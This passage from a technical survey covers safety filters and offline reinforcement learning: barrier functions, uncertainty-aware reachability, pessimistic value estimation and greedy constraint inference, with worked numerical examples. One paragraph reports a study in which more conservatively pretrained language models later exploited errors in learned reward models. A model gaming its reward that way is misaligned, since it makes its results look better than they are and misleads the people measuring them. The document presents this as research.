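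A control barrier function is a standard tool for this. It assigns each state x a number B(x) that is positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts a command only if B falls no faster than a limit that shrinks to zero at the boundary, so the robot can approach the boundary only more and more slowly. If the controller's command fails, the filter substitutes the nearest command that passes.

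Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn B from safe demonstrations alone. Training also requires examples of unsafe states, so they generate them. They first train a model to predict what the demonstrators do in each state. At a demonstrated state, they then draw random actions, keep those to which the model assigns a low probability, and use a second model to predict the state one step later, which they label unsafe. For this filter, "unseen" therefore means one improbable action away from a demonstration, and the designer sets the probability threshold. Some of the labels may be wrong, because an improbable action can also lead to a safe state.

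They tested the filter in two simulations, using camera images as input. In the first, a controller steered a round robot straight toward a goal in a ten-metre room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room without the filter and 0.28% with it. In the second, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angle turns. The filter cut the share of time in collision from 81% to 1.56%.

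A simple density threshold on actions could also reduce collisions, but only by interfering more than the barrier function did. At its strictest setting, it left collision rates of 2.48% and 8.78%. Interference, measured as the sum of squared changes to the controller's commands, was 189 for the density filter and 109 for the barrier function in the room, and 751 and 278 in the corridor. A filter based on disagreement among several models barely reduced collisions at any of its three settings.

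Both of these simpler filters tried 200 random actions at each step and, if none passed the threshold, let the controller's original command through. A stricter threshold can therefore leave the robot with less protection. A filter could instead stop the robot, like the fallback car that stands still in the driving experiments of Lindner and colleagues. Stopping is a sensible default in an empty corridor but would be a poor one on a level crossing.

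The room test suited the forbid-unseen rule. Castañeda and colleagues made its 5,000 recordings by applying random actions and discarding every recording with a collision or an exit from the room. A demonstrator who moves at random does not prefer one safe place to another, so a large area missing from half a million recorded positions probably is unsafe. The driving data were sparser and less varied. They consisted of 450 five-second recordings of a person driving carefully along one corridor, so the absence of a manoeuvre is weaker evidence that it is dangerous. The researchers also note that training checks the barrier conditions only at a finite number of points, so nothing guarantees that the robot will stay in familiar states.

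### Filters that plan with a learned model

More recent filters plan several steps ahead with a world model. This is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a classifier on labelled failures to mark latent states as forbidden. They then used the model's predictions to find actions that keep the robot out of those states.

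A world model can be badly wrong about situations it has no data for. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a danger zone. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place if it entered the zone, so the route through the zone looked safe.

Their filter forbids the failures that the classifier recognises and every predicted step about which the model is too uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they train several extra networks to make the same prediction and estimate how noisy the outcome is. The filter subtracts this noise from the total spread of the predictions, which leaves the disagreement caused by a lack of data. It then computes, for each state, whether any sequence of actions avoids both the failures and the uncertain steps, and it overrides the controller when the next step would leave no such sequence.

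The threshold for "too uncertain" comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from held-back data. The researchers score each held-back trajectory by roughly its highest uncertainty, then sort the scores. With 99 trajectories and a tolerated error of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of scoring above it. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour, but it does not guarantee that dangerous behaviour will cross the threshold.

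In a test with the simulated car, 1,000 safe trajectories never entered the danger zone. The filter with the calibrated threshold recognised 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised 98% of the safe states but only 43% of the unsafe ones. Lowering it by 0.3 gave 85% and 96%. Small changes in what counts as new can therefore change how many states are classified, and in this test a threshold that was too loose did much more harm than one that was too strict.

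The same researchers also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The 3,000 training trajectories included safe and unsafe attempts. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
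| Trained on successes only, unfamiliar steps forbidden | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Labelled failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, with noise left in the uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The method in the third row comes closest to simply forbidding everything unseen, yet more than a quarter of its attempts failed. Adding examples of failure lowered the failure rate to 20%. The filter in the last row had the lowest failure rate but was too restrictive. It left 28% of the attempts unfinished, and its success rate was lower than with no filter. Two methods that relied on pessimistic value estimates instead of forbidding unfamiliar steps failed in 33% and 41% of the attempts.

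Seo and colleagues also used the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with 720 recorded attempts as training data. They replayed 50 sequences of commands that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with this filter than with one that guarded only against the labelled failures.

### What counts as seen

All these methods compare new situations with recorded ones using a list of features, and the length of the list matters. Suppose the porter robot's state includes 20 details that have nothing to do with safety, such as whether each of 20 lamps is on. The lamps have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If demonstrators stood at one spot in a corridor under 10,000 of these, they covered 0.95% of them. The literal rule would then forbid the robot to stand at that spot under the other 99%, although people had stood there 10,000 times without harm. Each additional lamp doubles the number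 of combinations and so halves the coverage.

A distance threshold helps, but the result depends heavily on its value. If the demonstrated patterns are scattered at random, permitting any pattern that differs from a recorded one in a single lamp raises coverage to about 18%. Permitting two differences raises it to about 87%.

Now suppose the spot is inside the X-ray room and one of the 20 lamps is the warning light that comes on when the machine is running. The demonstrators entered only while it was off. A threshold that allows one difference lets the robot in with the light on if the other 19 lamps match a recorded pattern. The threshold treats the warning light like any other lamp because nothing in the recordings shows that it matters more.

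A designer who knows which lamps are irrelevant can delete them from the description. With only the warning light left, there are two situations. The demonstrators covered one, and the rule correctly allows that one and forbids the other. If the designer also deletes the warning light, the two situations become one, which the demonstrators covered, so the rule lets the robot walk in while the machine is running. The rule's main advantage is that it can allow a dangerous state only if a demonstrator went there, but this holds only if the description distinguishes the dangerous state from the safe one.

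The hull has the same weakness. For their driving experiments, Lindner and colleagues reduced the features to four. Any policy whose averages on those four features lie within the demonstrators' range counts as familiar, whatever else it does. If the true constraint depends on a fifth feature, the proof of safety no longer applies.

Filters that work from camera images learn their features, so the designer has less control over what they retain. The network of Castañeda and colleagues compresses each image of the room into three numbers and is trained to reconstruct the image and predict the next one. A warning light covering a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction error, so the network may drop it even if it matters more than anything else in the image. A moving shadow covers many pixels, so the network may use part of the three numbers to encode it. Seo and colleagues assume that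 no visual distractions appear while their robot operates.

Practitioners can test for both errors before they use the rule. They can change an irrelevant detail in a recorded situation, such as the lighting, and check that the rule still permits the situation. Then they can make a change that they know is dangerous and check that the rule forbids the result.

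## Pessimism about untried actions in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning developed a rule similar to the forbid-unseen rule while solving a problem that has little to do with safety. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying anything in the environment. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The dataset doesn't label any step as forbidden, and the people or programs that generated it may have been reckless or incompetent. The learner only tries to collect reward, and it tends to fail by overestimating the value of actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

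### Why untried actions look good

Most methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For each recorded step, the learner adjusts its estimates towards

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. The dataset usually shows only a few of those actions. The learner has to guess the value of the others, and the maximum picks out whichever guess is most inflated.

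Suppose a learner knows that a familiar action is worth 1. Ten untried actions are each worth 0, but the learner's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5, and there is an 82% chance that at least one exceeds 1, in which case the learner prefers an action that is worth 0. The formula also copies the inflated value back to the previous state, and then to the one before it. If each copy adds an excess of 1 and γ is 0.99, the total excess can grow to 100.

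A learner with access to the environment would soon try the overrated action and correct its mistake. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online algorithms even inflate uncertain estimates on purpose, to send the agent where it can collect useful data. Offline, the same optimism produces a policy that chooses actions with little support in the data and fails when deployed.

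Pessimism reverses this by assigning low value to actions or states that the dataset does not support. In its strictest form, the learner considers every model of the environment that agrees with the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models. This reduces the data the learner needs. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the standard guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy the learner might consider. With pessimism, the learner can compete with any single policy the data cover well.

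### A penalty that shrinks with the visit count

The simplest mechanism subtracts a penalty Γ from the estimated value of each state-action pair:

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + average of V̂(s′) − Γ(s, a)

Here r̂ is the estimated reward and V̂(s′) is the pessimistic value of the next state, averaged over the next states predicted from the data. In a small environment, Γ can be c/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) counts how often the pair appears in the data and c sets the strength of the pessimism, so the penalty halves when the count quadruples.

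An invented one-step choice with c = 4 shows the effect:

| Action | Visits | Average reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Occasional | 4 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Tried once | 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The learner takes the familiar action although it has the lowest average. An action with no visits has no average, so the algorithm gives it the lowest value the task allows. A high enough return can outweigh the penalty, but not the forbid-unseen rule. If the single trial had returned 14, the third action would have had a value of 10, and the learner would have chosen it.

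### A low-reward state for everything unknown

Counting fails when states are continuous, because hardly any pair occurs twice. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a learned model of the environment instead. They train the model on the dataset and divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. They then add an artificial state called HALT, from which there is no way out, and change the model in two ways:

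- Any unknown pair leads straight to HALT.
- The agent receives a reward of −κ on every step it spends in HALT, and the ordinary reward everywhere else.

Finally, they search for the best policy in this altered model. A policy that wanders into unknown territory gets stuck there and keeps paying.

A state-action pair counts as known only if the learner can guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are within a distance α of the true ones. In practice the learner can't check this directly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual substitute, a threshold on how much several models disagree. The filters of Seo and colleagues use a similar signal.

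Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered model can exceed its true value only by a small amount, which depends on α and on errors in the estimated starting states. A policy that looks good in the model is therefore nearly as good in reality. The cost is that the best policy may pass through unknown territory and look bad. Their bound on this loss contains the term

2R/(1 − γ) × E[γ^T]

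where R is the largest possible reward per step and T is the step at which the best policy first enters the unknown region. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total reward lies between −100 and 100. If the best policy enters unknown territory immediately, the term is 200, which guarantees nothing. If it enters after 100 steps, the term is 73, and after 500 steps it is 1.3.

On standard benchmarks, MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset. The best earlier algorithm led in 5.

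### Pushing values down off the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither counts nor a model. It adds a second term to the error that the learner minimises when fitting Q. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) writes this term, for each state in the data, as

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions

The sum runs over all actions, and its logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest value. The learner can reduce the term by lowering unusually high values or by raising the values of recorded actions.

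Suppose the recorded action has a value of 1 and two untried actions have values of 1 and 3. The term is then 3.24 − 1 = 2.24. If both untried values fall to 0, it drops to 0.55. Recorded actions mostly keep their values because the ordinary fitting error keeps them close to what the rewards in the data support, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. Untried actions have no such constraint. A weight α sets the strength of the term. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions and with a suitable α, the learned values are a lower bound on the true value of the current policy.

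CQL's underestimate of an action's value depends on how often the action appears in the data, regardless of how good it is. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates this underestimate to the Pearson χ² divergence between the learned policy and the policy that generated the data. For a policy that always takes an action that appears in the data with probability p, this divergence is 1/p − 1, which is 0.11 if p is 90% and 9 if p is 10%. A good action that appears only occasionally among bad ones therefore looks much worse than it is. In the paper's tests on two simulated robots, CQL did worse as the share of random behaviour in the dataset rose.

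### What is in use now

Later methods still rely on these ideas. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) note in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that most offline algorithms penalise actions outside the dataset. *A Tutorial* (2025) still lists CQL among the best-performing methods, alongside clipped double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation by using the lower of two learned values. It also mentions possible replacements, such as normalising the network's internal features or periodically resetting parts of it.

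*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's absorbing state but gives it a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. This deters the learner only if it could otherwise expect a positive total reward. In a task that gives a negative reward for every step, like crossing the bridges, a state worth 0 would be the best place to be. Anyone relying on such a state for safety should therefore check the sign of the rewards.

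### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps the learner close to the data, its behaviour may depend more on the data than on the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training ordinary offline algorithms on standard datasets in which every reward had been replaced with 0, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward.

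One of the tasks uses the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for every step it stays upright. The medium dataset comes from a mediocre policy that lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, lasted 808 steps when trained on the true reward and more than 997 with each of the three wrong rewards. The negated reward penalizes the robot for every step it stays upright, so a learner guided by reward alone would have gained by falling early.

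The table gives ATAC's scores, measured with the true reward, on this dataset and three others. Expert recordings of the hopper score about 109 on this scale.

| Dataset | Recording policy | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker (two legs), medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
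| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The last two rows show the limits. The medium-replay data come from many different policies, so a policy can stay within them in many ways, and the learner needs the reward to choose a good one. The half-cheetah can't fall, and all its recordings are equally long, so a policy can stay within the data without running well. On the medium-expert mixture, ATAC with a wrong reward did worse than the average recording.

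### Recordings that stop before the fall

The hopper result depends on when the recordings stop. The simulator ends an episode when the robot's height drops too low, its body tilts too far or a joint moves too fast. Li, Misra and colleagues point out on the project page for *Survival Instinct in Offline RL* that the data are therefore safe even though the recording policy was not. The policy fell often, but each recording stops as the fall begins, so it contains only upright states.

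A policy trained to imitate the medium recordings kept the robot up for only 541 steps. Each action it copies is in the data, but a sequence of them can still lead to the point where the recordings break off. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to states near the end of a broken-off recording, because the data doesn't show what happens next. It therefore prefers actions whose consequences stay within the recordings for longer, and it can combine parts of different recordings to keep the robot up longer than a typical recording does.

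For this to work, Li and colleagues also had to edit the data. In the runs with wrong rewards, they removed the final step of every recording that ended in a fall. That step is marked as the end of the episode, after which there is no more reward. If they had kept it, falling would have counted as familiar behaviour with a known outcome. Under the negated reward, falling would also have been attractive, because it would have ended the negative rewards. The removal alone doesn't explain the good scores. ATAC trained on the true reward scored 88.1 on the medium hopper data without the final steps, close to its 84.8 with them.

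### The theorem

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote down. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the distribution behind the data gives the pair no probability, and 0 otherwise. The learner then approximately solves

maximise the recorded reward, subject to: expected total of c ≤ 0

Only a policy that always stays within the data satisfies this constraint exactly. The constraint is therefore the forbid-unseen rule, here a side effect of avoiding overestimation. Li and colleagues call this effect a survival instinct.

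The proof relies on a property Li and colleagues call admissibility. An algorithm is R-admissible if, with enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards on the data and falls no lower than −R elsewhere. One such function is the recorded reward minus a penalty for each step off the data, and a policy that does well under it rarely leaves the data. A more pessimistic algorithm is admissible for a larger R, which allows a larger penalty. Li and colleagues show that R must be at least K/δ + 2, where δ is the tolerated departure from the data and K limits how much recorded reward a policy could gain by departing. Halving δ therefore roughly doubles the pessimism required.

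They prove admissibility for nine algorithms, including ATAC and MOReL. CQL is not among them.

The safety part of the guarantee bounds the average probability, over time, that the policy has already left the data, with early steps counting more. The bound shrinks as pessimism and the dataset grow, but it isn't zero. The performance part guarantees that the policy is close to optimal for the true reward, even if the recorded reward is wrong. This part also requires that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the recorded reward does well on the true one, a condition Li and colleagues call a positive bias.

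They prove that several kinds of dataset have this bias:

- The wrong reward ranks policies in the same order as the true one.
- An optimal policy made the recordings, so staying within the data means doing what it did. A deterministic policy that is nearly optimal will also do. An expert who occasionally tries bad actions may not, because those actions then belong to the data.
- Longer recordings show better behaviour. This often happens when someone stops an attempt that is going badly.

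Both parts also assume that the data cover at least one optimal policy. The safety conclusion requires weaker assumptions about the reward. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, then with high probability a pessimistic learner visits only safe states.

A small grid illustrates the third kind of bias. The true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stopped early when the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The policy that made the recordings was poor, and a learner that imitated it failed. A learner with a visit-count penalty found the key under all three wrong rewards, because the longest recordings were those in which the agent reached it.

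### How far the experiments support the theorem

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms: ATAC, CQL, PSPI (another provably pessimistic method), and two popular methods without an explicit pessimism term. The effect was strongest for ATAC and PSPI. On the medium walker data, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward. The removal of the final steps from the data explains this drop at least as well as the wrong reward does, since CQL scored only 2.1 with the true reward once those steps were missing.

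They also tested 15 robot-arm tasks, such as inserting a peg or opening a drawer. In each dataset, 100 of the 110 recordings came from a competent program with random noise added to its actions. On the peg task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time on new goals, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with wrong rewards. But on a bin-picking task, imitation reached 72% and ATAC only 41% with the true reward, so pessimism doesn't make up for an algorithm that struggles with the task. The researchers had also treated reaching the goal as the end of an episode, and they note that the original environment, where every recording has the same length, generally wouldn't have the bias.

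The most direct test of safety used 16 datasets from a benchmark in which a simulated point or car must avoid hazards. Li and colleagues deleted every step that incurred a safety cost, then ran ATAC on the rest without telling it about any constraint. They report that it stayed within the cost limit on 9 datasets, while the best specialised algorithm for each dataset, which could also learn from the unsafe steps, did so on 7.

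On four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, although its data contained no costly steps. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets make a safe policy hard to learn, because the specialised algorithms also struggled. Deleting the unsafe steps may also leave fragments that no policy can follow from start to finish. The remaining data would then contain no safe way to do the task, and the theorem's conditions would fail.

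### Unsupported is not the same as unsafe

Pessimism works as a safety method when the data contain only safe states. This was true in these experiments because recordings had been ended early or unsafe steps deleted. The penalty depends on how scarce the data are, regardless of whether a state is dangerous.

Suppose a hospital trains a robot on logs in which porters cut through the X-ray room 10,000 times while the machine was running and used a safe back corridor once. Both routes earn a reward of 10 because nobody recorded the radiation. With the penalty of 4/√n from earlier, the shortcut is worth 9.96 and the corridor 6, so the robot takes the dangerous route because porters used it more often. A constraint learner avoids this error by assuming that its demonstrators were safe. Nothing guarantees this for operational logs, so practitioners must remove unsafe behaviour from them before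 relying on pessimism to protect people.

Model-based pessimism can also allow a dangerous state that nobody ever entered. MOReL treats a state-action pair as known if the learner can predict what will happen next, and a good model may predict that well beyond the recordings. If the third bridge in the opening example has the same surface as the others, models trained on the upper bridge may agree about how the robot will move across it. The pair then counts as known, and the learner crosses. The models cannot predict a second lion, because no lion appears in the data. The same applies to rules that have no physical effect, such as a ban on entering a private garden. Kidambi and colleagues regard better representations as progress, because they enlarge the known region. But a learner that relies on the unknown region to keep it away from unstated prohibitions loses protection as the known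 region grows.

Conversely, Kidambi and colleagues note that the detector can flag a state-action pair as unknown even where the model is accurate, if the learner can't guarantee that accuracy. A sound bridge with an unusual surface would then be off limits because the learner has too little data on it.

Like the forbid-unseen rule, pessimism doesn't depend on why an action is missing from the data, so it doesn't use the evidence in the demonstrator's choices. Some offline methods use that evidence to infer an explicit constraint from the same data. A later section describes these methods.

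Li and colleagues think learning from safe data alone is useful where collecting examples of harm would be unethical, as in medicine. They also warn that the learner will reproduce social biases in the data, and that changing the rewards may not remove them. If a log contains only one way of treating a group of patients, a pessimistic learner will tend to keep using it even when a new reward favours another.

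### How much pessimism is too much

Ni and colleagues illustrate a drawback of strong pessimism with two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays on machine 0, which pays out half the time, so machine 1's payout rate is unknown. Predictions from models trained on the data disagree about ten times as much on machine 1 as on machine 0. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the learner plays machine 0 forever, even if machine 1 pays out every time.

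Their alternative keeps the full range of plausible models and trains the agent to do well on average across them. The agent tries machine 1 briefly and then settles on the better machine. It earns slightly less than the pessimist if machine 1 is worse and much more if machine 1 is better. On 33 benchmark datasets, a method built on this idea was competitive with the leading pessimistic algorithms and set records on 7. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

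The method controls overestimation by simulating several hundred steps with the learned models before it relies on a learned value. With γ = 0.99, a value estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 simulated steps but only 8% after 256, so an inflated estimate does less harm in a longer simulation. It still uses disagreement between the models to decide where to stop a simulation, but it doesn't penalize the agent for reaching that point.

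This trade is sensible when a bad trial loses one bet. It is less attractive when the untried option is a bridge that may have a lion on it, because the agent has to cross to find out. Benchmarks that score average reward don't measure that difference.

When a constraint must hold while the agent is still learning, more pessimism makes the agent satisfy it more reliably but lowers its reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) found this with SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from an existing safe policy and improves on it through exploration.

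The same question arises when developers fine-tune language models on a fixed set of human preferences. A common method, direct preference optimisation, keeps the model close to a reference model that has learned from the data. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) attributes the resulting over-caution to requiring the model's outputs to be distributed like the data. It proposes a support constraint instead, which only prevents outputs the data don't support. If 10% of the recorded answers are good, a model under a support constraint can give a good answer every time, while a distribution constraint pushes it back towards 10%. The support constraint is closer to the forbid-unseen rule, which also ignores how often things appear in the data.

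Strong pessimism can also cause problems in later online training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three strengths of conservatism, then continued training it online against learned reward models. They measured its true performance on mathematics problems with known answers. The more conservative the first stage, the more the model later exploited errors in the learned rewards. With only three strengths, this ordering would arise by chance one time in six, so the evidence is weak. They argue for calibrated rather than maximal pessimism.

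Calibrating pessimism requires some measure of performance. For ATAC, Li and colleagues tried four settings of the coefficient that controls pessimism for each combination of dataset and reward, ran the resulting policies in the simulator, and kept the setting with the best score under the true reward. On the medium hopper data, they chose 10 for the true reward, 100 for the zero and random rewards, and 1 for the negated reward. Even the policies trained on wrong rewards therefore benefited from the true reward, because it was used to choose their settings.

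The choice was also noisy. With the random reward on one hopper dataset, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the two tuning runs and 58.8 in the ten final runs. A practitioner who can't safely try policies in the environment has no such scores and has to set the strength of the pessimism from outside knowledge of how harmful a mistake would be.

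## Choosing the smallest constraint step by step

Unlike pessimism, the minimal-constraint rule depends on why an action is missing from the data. The standard way to apply the rule is a greedy algorithm by Scobee and Sastry, which starts with nothing forbidden and adds one prohibition at a time, always choosing the one that the demonstrators are least likely to have respected by chance. The next section describes a neural version that Anwar and colleagues developed from this algorithm.

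### Candidates and steps

The algorithm works from a list of minimal constraints. Each forbids one state, one action in every state, or one feature, meaning every state-action pair with some property, such as driving on gravel. Larger constraint sets are combinations of these. Scobee and Sastry considered searching all the combinations with a penalty on size, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of minimal constraints. Their test grid has 81 states, eight moves and three features, which gives 92 minimal constraints and about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations.

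The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Strike out every candidate that any demonstration violates.
2. For each remaining candidate, use the maximum-entropy model to compute Φ, the share of trajectories that would violate it at least once under the constraints added so far.
3. Select the candidate with the largest Φ.
4. Measure how much closer the model's predictions come to the recordings if this candidate is forbidden. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, add the candidate and return to step 2. Otherwise discard it and stop.

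Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums P_D(τ) × ln(P_D(τ)/P(τ)) over the recorded trajectories. Here P_D(τ) is the share of the recordings that follow trajectory τ, and P(τ) is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the model predicts the recorded shares exactly.

Forbidding a state also forbids every action certain to lead there. If that leaves another state with no permitted action, the algorithm forbids that state too, and it repeats the check until it finds no more such states. For example, forbidding the only exit of a one-way street forbids the whole street.

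### The four routes again

In the earlier example, a demonstrator made seven trips by route B and three by route C, and never used A or D. Step 1 removes B and C from the candidate constraints because the demonstrator used them, which leaves A and D.

| Candidate | Φ | Divergence before | Divergence after | Fall | Decision at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.4% | 1.098 | 0.007 | 1.09 | Accept |
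| D, with A closed | 0.49% | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Reject |

The algorithm closes A, leaves D open and stops. Without the threshold, it would have closed D as well.

### What the threshold measures

Forbidding a candidate that no demonstration violates multiplies the probability of every recorded trajectory by 1/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the probability under the model that a trajectory violates the candidate. The divergence therefore falls by −ln(1 − Φ). A threshold of 0.1 accepts such a candidate if Φ is more than 9.5%.

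This calculation does not use the number of recorded trips, which is why Scobee and Sastry chose the divergence. The probability of a whole recording changes with the number of demonstrations, even if each demonstration is equally probable, so it is an awkward basis for a stopping rule. But the strength of the evidence also changes with the number of demonstrations, and the threshold does not account for that.

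Suppose the demonstrator makes only two trips, both by B. The algorithm closes A, as before. C is now a candidate too, because neither trip used it, and forbidding it lowers the divergence by 0.31. The algorithm therefore closes C, although C is safe. With A closed and C open, two trips would both miss C 54% of the time, so missing it twice is little evidence that C is forbidden.

Suppose the demonstrator makes 1,000 trips, none of them by D. If D were open, the probability of this would be 0.007. Forbidding D still lowers the divergence by 0.005, so the algorithm still leaves D open.

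The probability that N trips all miss an open candidate is exp(−N × fall), so replacing the fixed threshold with 3/N keeps this probability to at most 5%. With two trips, the threshold would be 1.5 and the algorithm would accept nothing, not even A. With ten trips, it would be 0.3 and the algorithm would accept A but not D. With 1,000 trips, it would be 0.003 and the algorithm would accept both. A longer list of candidates needs a stricter threshold, because each additional candidate is another one that the trips could miss by chance. For the 92 candidates on the test grid, keeping the risk of even one false acceptance below 5% takes a threshold of about 7.5/N.

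The fixed threshold has one advantage, which is that it is less sensitive to small errors in the reward. With 1,000 trips, such an error can make a permitted state look forbidden. If D were muddy, and the demonstrator disliked the mud as much as two extra steps, the probability of 1,000 trips without D would be 51% instead of 0.7%. The trips by B and C would look almost the same either way, so they could not reveal the error. A threshold of 3/N would wrongly close D, while the fixed threshold ignores candidates with such small predicted shares.

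Bayesian methods account for the number of trips without a cut-off. With a prior probability of 10%, the formula from Stocking and colleagues gives C a 17% chance of being forbidden after the two trips and D a 94% chance after the 1,000. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best estimate. Their method can also learn from partial trajectories and isolated state-action pairs.

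Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aim to return a constraint that is, with that probability, at least as strict as the true one. In their lane-change example, people may disagree about whether a manoeuvre is safe. The method models the unknown share who would call it safe with a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, and uses the value that the true share exceeds with 90% probability. If each comparable demonstration counted as one vote for "safe" and nothing counted against, this value would be 0.32 after one vote, 0.79 after nine and 0.98 after 99.

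The constraint therefore starts strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate. If the best policy under it earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations. In practice a neural network estimates the votes, so the stated confidence is only as reliable as its estimates. The guarantee limits violations that the constraint fails to cover, but it doesn't limit over-restriction. For example, with a prior of 10%, the ten original trips leave D just over 10% likely to be forbidden, so a constraint required to be strict enough with 90% confidence would close D.

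### How much the greedy choice can lose

Adding the best candidate at each step does not always produce the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on the loss. After i steps, the chosen set rules out at least a fraction

1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

of the probability that the best possible set of i candidates would rule out. The fraction is 100% for one step, 75% for two, 70% for three and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 63%.

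The bound comes from a known result on maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as much as possible. Suppose the best i candidates together rule out a share S of the trajectories. Whatever the algorithm has chosen so far, adding all i of them would close the gap between its current total and S. So at least one of them closes at least 1/i of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step leaves at most (i − 1)/i of the gap, so after i steps the total falls short of S by at most ((i − 1)/i)^i of S.

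The bound concerns probability, so a set of constraints can satisfy it and still forbid the wrong states. In an invented station hall, the model predicts that 30% of walkers will use the west gate, 30% the east gate and 40% neither. It also predicts that 32% will pass a kiosk, half of them on the way to each gate. The kiosk is safe, but nobody passes it because it leads only to the gates, which are both forbidden.

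The algorithm forbids the kiosk first because that rules out 32% of the trajectories, while forbidding either gate rules out 30%. It then forbids one gate, which adds 14 percentage points. After two steps it has ruled out 46% of the trajectories, which is 77% of the 60% that the two gates alone would have ruled out, just inside the bound. The third step forbids the other gate. Forbidding the kiosk then rules out nothing that the gates don't, but it stays forbidden because the algorithm never removes a constraint. A simple fix is to delete each constraint in turn at the end and restore it only if the divergence rises noticeably.

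### Tests on a grid and on people

The nine-by-nine grid described earlier has constraints on states, actions and features. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected constraints of all three kinds, each matching a true one, but it missed the ban on up-left moves. That ban has a Φ close to zero, like route D. The algorithm accepts candidates from largest Φ to smallest, so a threshold low enough to include the ban would first admit every safe candidate with a larger Φ that the demonstrators happened not to demonstrate.

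Scobee and Sastry varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each combination. They counted a selected constraint as a false positive if the true system did not contain it. Lower thresholds produced more false positives, and more demonstrations produced fewer. The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but extra demonstrations visit more safe states, and step 1 removes those states from the list. Under the model, a safe candidate with a Φ of 9.5% is still on the list after ten trips with probability 37%, after 30 trips with probability 5% and after 100 trips with probability 0.005%.

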